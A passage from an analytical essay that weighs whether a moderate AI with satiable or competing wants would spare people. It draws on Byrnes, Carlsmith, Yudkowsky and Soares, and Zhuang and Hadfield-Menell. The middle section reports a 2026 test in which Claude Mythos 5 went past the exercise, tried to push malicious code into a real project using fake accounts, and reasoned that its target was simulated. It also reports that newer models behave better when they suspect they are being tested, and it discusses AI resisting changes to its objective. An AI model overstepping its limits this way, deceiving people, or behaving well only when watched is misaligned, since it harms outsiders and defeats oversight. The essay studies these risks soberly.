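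An AI with a mixture of wants raises a further problem, because the strong ones might delete the weak ones. An AI that wants both X and Y could get more X if it stopped wanting Y. Byrnes tentatively expects such an AI to keep both wants if each has diminishing returns, and a small example shows why. Suppose the value to it of x units of one thing and y of the other is

V = ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y)

and it has 10 units to spend. An even split is worth 3.58. If it deleted its want for Y, it would go on to spend all 10 units on X, which is worth only 2.40 by the standard it uses now. So it leaves its wants alone.

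Now let Y be the welfare of people, and suppose the AI cares about it a tenth as much, so that V = ln(1 + x) + 0.1 ln(1 + y). Deleting that concern would still lower V, but with 10 units of resources the loss is only about 0.0004, and almost any practical convenience would outweigh it. With 1,000 units the loss is about 0.36. On these assumptions, a weak concern for people is less likely to be deleted if the AI expects to have a lot of resources.

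All of this assumes that the AI values people's welfare as an end. If its kindness is just an impulse, like the unloved curiosity, the AI would lose nothing it values by deleting it. So the argument depends heavily on whether training produces values or only habits, and a model's ordinary good behavior is consistent with either.

### Where second-order desires come from

The honest AI and the cheesecake baker are both content with what they want, unlike Frankfurt's dieter, who craves sugar and wishes she didn't. Byrnes expects future AI to be ruthless, but he thinks people who share this view should explain why humans mostly aren't. He offers an explanation in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025).

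Byrnes starts with a simple agent that wants certain things and works out how to get them. Wanting X mainly leads the agent to get X. If getting X is good, then wanting X is good too, and the agent will want to go on wanting it, so its second-order desires match its first-order ones. It may feel torn between two wants that compete for its time, but Byrnes doesn't expect it to have the kind of inner conflict that people have over candy or homework. Reflection would mostly help it pursue its existing wants more effectively.

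A second-order desire can differ from the first-order desire if wanting X has some effect besides getting X. That would happen if other people could read the agent's mind, or if the agent's own reward system responded to its thoughts. Byrnes believes the human brain works in the second way, and he calls the drive responsible Approval Reward. When a person and somebody they like are paying attention to each other, the other's pleasure feels good and the other's displeasure feels bad. The response then spreads to situations where the other person is absent but easy to imagine. Eventually someone can feel proud of a plan that nobody has heard about, or ashamed of a secret craving. In Byrnes's view, the desires people endorse are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols, if those people could read minds.

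Byrnes thinks a person saving to buy a car in three months usually starts to benefit at once, because they feel proud of the plan and tell friends about it, or at least imagine telling them. On this view, self-control involves more immediate reward than the usual picture of accepting something unpleasant now for a later benefit.

People often behave well even when nobody can tell, but ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce this. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes thinks the robot would come to want someone to notice it following them. It would then have no reason to follow them when it was sure that nobody could tell. To explain compassion in people, Byrnes suggests that part of the brain learns to recognize other people, but updates only when a person is actually present. At other times it still responds to thoughts about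 people. Someone who secretly harms a stranger would therefore still feel bad about it, and wouldn't gradually learn that secret harm goes unpunished.

If Byrnes is right, reflective endorsement is partly another competing drive. The dieter refuses the cheesecake when her pride in refusing outweighs the appeal of the taste. This would explain why disapproval restrains some pornography users and not others, and it fits Hofmann's finding that people resisted temptation less often when someone nearby was giving in. But a theory that traces so much of human life to one drive can be made to fit almost any result, and the brain cells Byrnes holds responsible are still hypothetical.

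The theory also makes restraint depend on whom a person admires. One of Byrnes's readers described deliberately replacing the imagined judge with a fictional character, and then feeling proud of selfish acts for the first time. This is a single anecdote, but an AI that could edit itself might find it much easier to replace its judge. Byrnes says he has strong concerns that Approval Reward wouldn't work in a very capable AI, although he hasn't found an argument that rules the approach out.

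### Three ways to build a mind

Whether an AI would have anything like Approval Reward depends, according to Byrnes, on how people build it. He considers three possibilities.

Large language models learn mostly by imitating human writing, so they show some of the behavior that Approval Reward produces in people. Optimists find this encouraging, but pessimists think the behavior is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. Many researchers disagree with him, and if they are right, language models are the most important case to consider.

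Agents that learn mainly from reward would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, and nobody knows how to do that. Nearly all the reward functions in the research literature depend only on what an agent does or what happens in the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Even a correct copy of the human drive might work differently in an AI, because it wouldn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people. Companies might also decide that adding the drive would put them at a disadvantage.

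Ideal utility maximizers, the agents of economic theory, choose whatever leads to the outcomes they value most. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward can't be expressed in that framework in a way that would have the effects it has in humans.

Current systems don't fit neatly into one category, since they learn first from human text and then from reward. If Byrnes is right about both, training on human text gives a model something like a human conscience, and training on reward gives it reasons to work around one. Nobody knows how much reward training it takes for those reasons to outweigh the conscience.

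### Concepts learned from text

The optimists' best argument is that a language model learns concepts like "honesty" and "harmlessness" long before anyone trains it to be helpful. Carlsmith points out that it has to learn what these words mean in order to predict text, so training can then attach motives to the concepts. Natural selection couldn't make humans care about genetic fitness, because for nearly all of human history no human had the concept.

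Understanding honesty doesn't make anyone honest, as Carlsmith acknowledges, and con artists need to understand it very well. He claims only that early understanding makes honest motives more likely, and adds that fairly simple training has produced models that behave well in many situations they were never trained on. He complains that pessimists count each strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many times a model behaves well as evidence that it is easy. That's fair, though the two kinds of evidence needn't carry equal weight. A bank learns more about a cashier from one theft than from a thousand honest days, especially if the cashier knew about the cameras and may have been honest only because of them.

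Carlsmith also notes that when models have misbehaved, it has mostly been for reasons people can understand, such as finishing the task. He had yet to see a worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of something truly bizarre, although he thought this could change quickly.

Some developers now try to get a model to agree with its values as well as act on them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its models to have and which it uses in training them. Much of the document explains Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine the values in it and, on careful reflection, endorse them, a state the constitution calls reflective equilibrium. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same term for the point at which an AI's core preferences stop changing. Both sides expect reflection to reach a stable point, but they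 disagree about what the AI would value there.

The constitution defends this approach partly on safety grounds. A model that valued only conformity would have no other ethics to fall back on if it rejected conformity. The constitution also argues that values a mind has understood and endorsed are sturdier than values merely imposed on it, which it can rationalize away. In Byrnes's terms, Anthropic is trying to supply second-order desires directly, by training the model on a description of a character who has them.

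Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude's endorsement of the document isn't strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it shapes that endorsement. So that safety doesn't depend on Claude's agreement, the constitution also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, whether or not Claude accepts the arguments for doing so.

That last request seems wise, because training can easily produce agreement that is hard to interpret. A model that has learned to hold these values and one that has only learned to say it does would answer most questions about the constitution the same way. They would differ mainly in what they did when a task gave them a reason to act against those values.

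### Refusals that are not human

Even if AI values turn out strange, Carlsmith thinks people may still get a narrower kind of restraint. An AI doesn't need human reasons to reliably refuse to go rogue, meaning to seek power that people haven't given it. He compares this to image recognition, where a model may sort pictures of cats in a way that no person would and still be reliable enough for ordinary use. Similarly, a refusal that comes from alien drives only has to hold in the dangerous situations that an AI actually meets. Carlsmith grants that the strangeness makes it harder to predict when the refusal will fail.

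Yudkowsky has long argued that a capable agent will come to act as if it were maximizing one consistent measure of value, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can charge it a little for each swap and lead it in a circle, until it has what it started with and less money. A flat refusal to lie, whatever the consequences, doesn't look like maximizing anything, so a reflective AI might treat the refusal as a defect and repair it.

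Carlsmith is unconvinced, because the agent that won't lie has no circular preferences at any given moment. Each day it cares about not lying that day, and the mathematics allows preferences that change with time. Even if refusing to lie exposes the agent to some losses, they may be too small to matter. Someone who wants to get ahead in life, for example, would gain more from going to the gym or taking a public speaking class than from removing subtle inconsistencies in their preferences.

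Carlsmith seems right that the mathematics doesn't force an AI to drop its refusals. He is more worried about the loopholes an AI may find in its restrictions while pursuing a goal. For example, an AI that has to make money legally will make less than one that can get away with crime, so its goal gives it a reason to break the law. In 2026 researchers studied something very similar in detail.

### When judgment and action separate

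In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well AI systems could carry out cyberattacks. It asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left the internet connected, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty," according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*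 (2026).

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the fault might lie in its beliefs more than its values. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet connection.

A model on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and edited it to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They made as many as 16 such edits. Then they either let the model continue the task or stopped it to ask about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

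With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition therefore usually restrained the model, even though its own judgment that the attack was harmful had not.

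Five of the other six models in the replays had the same gap as Mythos 5. They often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three of the models, including Mythos 5.

Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the rest, the model had a judgment available but didn't consult it, and showed no sign of a struggle. These models therefore don't closely resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who struggles against his craving and loses.

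When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was simulated, it tended to reason toward the answer that let it continue. For example, it noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the instructions weren't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 became more likely to state that conclusion as the task went on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to finish the task, though they couldn't see the training details that might confirm this.

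The Mythos 5 case fits neither side's argument well. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about an AI that reflects carefully and endorses its strange goals, whereas Mythos 5 could state an ordinary human norm but failed to act on it. Its ability to state the norm supports the view that language models absorb human norms from text and training. But the objection from human moderation requires reflection to restrain conduct, and Mythos 5's reflection mostly produced excuses. The constitution's warning that a mind can rationalize away values imposed on it describes this failure quite well. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering direct questions than to long and difficult tasks. If so, asking a model whether it endorses its values is a poor way to predict what it will do.

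The institute also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios, again with safeguards off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not. The reasons are approximate because there were often several.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
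|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

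The two models that never attempted delivery apparently held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5 did so mostly because the attack would be hard to carry out, so a more capable model with the same motives might attempt it. Opus 5.5 did so mostly because it judged the attack wrong or not allowed, which is much closer to the restraint that defenders of human moderation have in mind.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, and in the replays Opus 5.5 didn't attack at all. Anthropic may have learned to connect a model's judgment to its actions, but the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs in the 100 scenarios. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being watched is like Byrnes's robot, which wants someone to notice it following the rules. Järviniemi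 and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

OpenAI's models changed in the other direction. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than either of the two earlier OpenAI models. That result is also hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results were fabricated in 89 percent of its runs. It may have attacked because it was confident that nobody could get hurt. In July, Mythos 5 wrongly made much the same claim about the maintainer.

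## Whether a moderate AI would still leave room for people

Suppose training produces an AI whose wants can be satiated, compete with one another and survive its own scrutiny. Yudkowsky and Soares could grant this and still deny premise 4, that people could live with the result, because moderation limits how hard an AI pursues its wants, and those wants may not include people.

### Diet drinks and contraception

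A woman who loves cola and worries about her weight has two conflicting wants. Before artificial sweeteners, she had to compromise, perhaps by allowing herself one can on Saturdays. Now she can drink diet cola every day. Competing drives and reflective endorsement both led her to it, since she wants to be thinner and approves of wanting that. But the drink has none of the energy that originally made sweetness worth pursuing. Neither want was for energy, so she lost nothing she cared about when it was removed.

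The semi-outsider reviewer pointed out that her genes may be no worse off, so contraception is a clearer case. A couple who wanted sex but not a fifth child once had to abstain some of the time or risk a pregnancy. Abstaining was the sort of moderation the objection describes. The pill removed the conflict by letting the couple have as much sex as they liked without the reproduction that selection had favored.

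So a conflict between wants may restrain people only until someone invents a way to satisfy both. The invention only has to provide what people wanted. A very capable AI would presumably be good at such inventions. If it wanted approving messages but also wanted to save effort, it might tolerate its users for a while and later find a source of approval that took less effort.

Soares uses imaginary offers to show how little people care about genetic fitness itself. In one, someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does the same evolutionary job better, such as getting them to settle in safe places with plenty of food. In another, someone offers to kill the person and turn their atoms into a machine devoted to spreading their genes. A person who cared only about fitness would accept both, but most people would find the second abhorrent.

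The obvious reply is that people love their children, which seems close to what selection favored. Soares answers that parents would still love children who gave up their genomes, for example by moving their minds into computers. One of his readers made a better reply. If humans colonize the galaxy, their intelligence will have let them spread their genes further than any other animal. More than eight billion people are already alive, so a mind with its own purposes can evidently serve its training target very well for a long time. But it does so by accident, and people would be relying on a similar accident if an AI cared about their welfare only as much as people care about their genes.

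### What a balanced agent leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about a robot that pursues only some of the things people value. In their model, the world has several features, and people always prefer more of each. The features share one budget, so once it is used up, raising one means lowering another. Each feature also has a minimum. People give the robot an objective that depends on only some of the features and rises whenever one of those does.

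The theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase a feature in its objective. This would raise the objective, so the state could not be final.

The example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four features: ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Each feature has a numerical value. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and the sum of the values measures how well things are going. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. Suppose no feature can fall below zero, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start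 at 7 each. The table shows what happens if the system raises revenue and engagement together.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Sum the system maximizes | Sum people care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

People gain at first, so they would have no warning from early results. The system also treats its own two goals even-handedly throughout. Diminishing returns on those goals wouldn't change the outcome. If the system valued each goal by the square root of the amount achieved, or by a function that approached a ceiling without reaching it, a little more would always be slightly better, so the system would still end in the last row.

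People's own diminishing returns make the problem worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people value each further gain in a feature less, and at least one feature left out of the AI's objective can fall far enough, then optimization can push people's welfare below any given level. This happens because extra revenue matters less to them as it grows, while the loss of everything else matters more.

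The theorem requires that the robot's utility keep rising as it gets more of what it is built to pursue. Suppose instead that the recommender's utility stopped rising once revenue and engagement reached 4 each. It would then need only 32 of the 100 units in the budget, leaving enough for diversity and well-being to reach 5.8 each. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to true satiation, though it still applies to diminishing returns. But the recommender would gain no utility from people getting the other 68 units, so it would have no reason to avoid destroying them by accident.

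The shared budget is also a strong assumption. A factory owner who cares only about profit still has a reason to keep workers well enough to work. The model leaves out links of this kind. Such links might protect people for a while from an AI that needed human labor, but they would weaken as machines took over the work.

### Chimpanzees and the price of sparing people

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of neglect without malice in *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anybody wants them dead. People also want land and wood, and enough of them want these so much more than they care about chimpanzees that they destroy the habitat. Having plenty of land already doesn't stop them, because they can keep it and take the chimpanzees' land too.

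A million farmers who each clear a field to feed four children can destroy a forest, even though each farmer is moderate. But chimpanzees survive in reserves because some people care about them. Soares similarly says that people kept horses after the animals stopped being economically useful because they like having them around.

Yudkowsky and Soares then list reasons why even an AI with limited wants might be disastrous:

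- It might need a whole solar system or galaxy before it had enough, and might see people as competitors for it.
- It might see people as a threat, since they could build a rival superintelligence.
- It might make the Earth uninhabitable while extracting resources for projects elsewhere, because its work would begin here.
- It might keep people alive in a condition they wouldn't choose.

The threat of a rival seems the most serious of these, because it applies even to an AI with a very small appetite. Redwood Research notes a political version of the problem, where meeting the basic needs of people who fundamentally oppose a regime can make it less stable. Still, an AI could deal with the threat without killing people, by taking away their ability to build rivals. Whether it did so would depend on how much harder this was than killing them and whether the AI cared about them.

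The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light. We can call that amount one unit and ask whether an AI would leave it to people. The table shows how moderation affects the answer by comparing three AIs that value x units of sunlight in different ways.

| Value of x units to the AI | Cost of sparing the Earth if it has only the Earth's unit | Cost if it has 2 billion units |
|---|---|---|
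| x | 1 | 1 |
| ln(1 + x) | 0.69 | 0.0000000005 |
| 1 − exp(−x) | 0.63 | practically zero |

Moderation therefore helps people, because a moderate AI would give up little by sparing them. Once it had the whole sun, the AI in the second row would spare them if their survival were worth even a billionth to it. The AI in the first row would need to care a billion times as much to spare them. But an AI that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to give up even a tiny amount for them.

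The middle column is more worrying. When an AI has only the Earth to work with, a moderate AI gives up almost as much by sparing it as an immoderate one would. It could build elsewhere first and leave most of the Earth alone, but that would probably be slower. So moderation protects people least at the beginning, when the AI has the fewest alternatives.

### What people would do with more power

People are the only known example of minds with many limited wants and a growing ability to satisfy them, so both sides of the dispute appeal to humanity's future. Yudkowsky and Soares think human moderation partly reflects a lack of options. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a more capable humanity probably wouldn't preserve nature as it is, but would remove the mosquitoes that kill children and perhaps anesthetize animals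 before larvae ate them alive. These changes would be kind, but they suggest that wanting to preserve something doesn't guarantee that it stays the same.

A reader of the bear fat experiment made the same argument about food. People who could engineer any food and alter their own taste buds would probably choose something much stranger than ice cream, and might give up physical food for simulated eating. Even people who love natural meat might want animals from environments designed to breed them for flavor. Another reader doubted that many of these people would accept such meat as natural. That seems right, and it suggests that some people care about how their food came about as well as how it tastes.

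The other side can point out that people rich enough to afford nearly any pleasure may still have children, meet friends for dinner and eat peaches. People also correct mistakes when they learn more, as many did with cigarettes, although some took up vaping. One writer who mostly shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism concedes that most people, even with godlike power, wouldn't take their friends apart and reassemble them in a more pleasing form.

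The two sides are largely describing different kinds of want. A want for a quality, such as sweetness, can be met by anything that has that quality. People in rich countries still eat fruit partly because growers have made it more appealing, for example by breeding seedless grapes. It is much harder to substitute for a particular individual, because a more amusing copy of a friend isn't the friend. Wealth and power change the first kind of want much more than the second. If an AI cared about people the way most people care about fruit, it might keep something it liked better instead.

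Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees with Kraus that developers can test and correct a mind in ways that evolution couldn't. But he doubts that they will anticipate enough new situations. His example is a digital copy of a person that edits itself until it wants only to do accounting. It remembers meals and walks but no longer cares about them. Language models have had practically no training on how to treat such a being, just as no early human had practice with contraception.

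### Hanson's descendants

Hanson objects that this kind of reasoning would condemn humanity's own future. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that culture can make people's values very different, and that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He says this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, and so our descendants will soon have values unlike ours, perhaps while we are still alive and weaker than they are.

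He grants that the most dramatic AI scenario involves much faster change, which he called implausible in 2023, and that a single AI would be less likely than a whole world of agents to respect the property of obsolete humans. But he doesn't see why it should matter much whether descendants are AIs or are born to and raised by humans. He says most people assume that future humans would share far more of their values than AI would, but can explain very little about why.

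In an exchange with Hanson that appears in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, suggested that people have core values that have changed little, such as experiencing happiness, and that biology keeps human values within limits that AI needn't have. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how varied human values can be.

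Carlsmith replies that Hanson relies too much on laws and social incentives, which might stop protecting people once AI systems held most of the hard power. He also argues that Hanson's conclusion doesn't follow. If future humans were going to make a world that nobody today would value even after careful thought, that would be a reason to steer the human future too, not to worry less about AI.

Carlsmith also thinks part of the objection survives. Some arguments for AI risk imply that a powerful enough optimizer with even slightly wrong values would create a worthless world. He points out that the same reasoning applies between humans, since two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness would each fill the universe with something the other thought worthless. He also asks why an AI's wants couldn't saturate if, as one might hope, people's selfish wants would saturate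 and leave room for their generous ones.

The best answer to Hanson seems to be that descendants with human bodies would protect present people without meaning to. Their values might be repugnant, but they would preserve breathable air, farmland and a tolerable climate because they would need these themselves. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, their objective would include most of what keeps a person alive. An AI needs electricity and a way to shed waste heat, and it could have both on a planet without breathable air.

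This answer is more about survival than about whether the future would be worth having, and it makes no exception for humans as such. Descendants who lived as software wouldn't need air either, so Hanson could fairly ask why they would be less dangerous than an AI. They would be just as dangerous if they had the same power and cared as little about people. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since they deny in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they are taking a tribal stand for humans against AI.

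A reader of Carlsmith's essay on Hanson raised a different difficulty. Clever people could in principle band together against everyone else but don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. AI systems with diverse wants might similarly fail to unite against humans, and might instead restrain one another as competing drives do within a person. But competition among AI systems helps people only if some of the systems have a reason to protect them.

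### Some weight on people

Moderation could be enough if an AI gave people some weight among its wants. The table of sunlight suggests that even an extremely small weight could suffice once the AI had other resources. A critic of Soares argues that the weight would probably be at least that large. Humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to the preferences of creatures too weak to demand anything, even though evolution was not directed at that outcome. AI systems learn from human writing and get rewards for appearing kind, so the critic sees no good reason to expect them to be a million times less kind than humans. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

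The critic adds that messy wants make kindness more likely, because each want is another chance for the AI to care about people. This argument has the same form as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about open-ended wants. If each of 50 drives again had a 5 percent chance, this time of including the right kind of concern for people, at least one very probably would. So anyone who thinks complexity makes insatiable wants likely should accept that it can make kind ones likely too.

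Yudkowsky and Soares would object to the 5 percent figure. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes several ways an AI could care a little about people and still produce bad results. The AI might grant every wish within a small budget, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might preserve the moral standards of the 2020s forever. It might count nearly every life form as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. If only one drive in a thousand included the right sort of concern, the chance that at least one of the 50 drives did would fall to about 1 in 20.

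They also expect an AI's other wants to distort its concern for people. Even if the AI devoted a millionth of its resources to people, it might not use them as someone with human values would, since it may prefer altered versions of the people it looks after. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on many details of how people are built, and that a very different mind would probably differ in those details. For example, power might corrupt an AI differently from how it corrupts people, in a way that nobody knew to guard against.

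Counting imaginary outcomes can't settle whether a moderate AI would leave room for people, because training doesn't choose among those outcomes at random. Human-written text contains a lot about what people mean by being left alone or getting what they want, which should make nematode paradises less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares's list suggests. But the critic's comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks. Most creatures that people look after have had little say in how they are treated, and farm animals have done badly even though many people care about animals.

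Giving the right goal a large weight is not always enough either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a very valuable goal through a useful intermediate state. The agent gets a large reward, M, for reaching the goal, but must then stay in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the designers mistakenly reward the intermediate state slightly as well, the agent can average M/20 per step by staying there. If each trip to the goal took 1,000 steps, including the time in the ordinary state, the agent would average only about M/1,000 per step by going, so it would never go. Similarly, an AI that cared greatly about people and slightly about gathering resources to help them might keep gathering resources instead of helping.

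### Firm limits on action

The alternative is to limit what an AI may do, whatever it wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an AI has to keep every feature omitted from its objective exactly as it is, and values the other features as people do, then whatever raises its objective also benefits people. The AI doesn't have to care about people for this to work. Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 5 each. With diversity and well-being fixed, it can raise revenue and engagement to 5 each, which increases the sum people care about from 12 to 20.

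However, someone has to specify what the robot must leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the list is long and partly unknown. An AI that refused to kill anyone could still cover farmland with solar panels. Harms thinks an aversion to harming people is an inadequate safeguard. In his most striking example, AI systems that disliked bloodshed could offer people a superstimulus more fun than sex and wait for them to die out. The earlier evidence on cocaine and pornography suggests that this wouldn't work on everyone, but it would be strange to rely on that.

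A rule against affecting the Earth's land, air or sunlight without permission would cover many more cases than a ban on killing, and an AI would have to obey it almost every time. The instruction that stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 replays failed in the other three, which would be a poor record for a rule protecting everyone's air.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for people to keep revising the robot's objective as they notice what it neglects. In their model, this guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere when they change its objective. People must also still be able to find features they care about more than the rest. A moderate AI might well meet the speed condition, because it would have less to gain from hurrying. But it could still resist changes to its objective, since an AI with modest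 wants may be just as attached to them as one with enormous wants.
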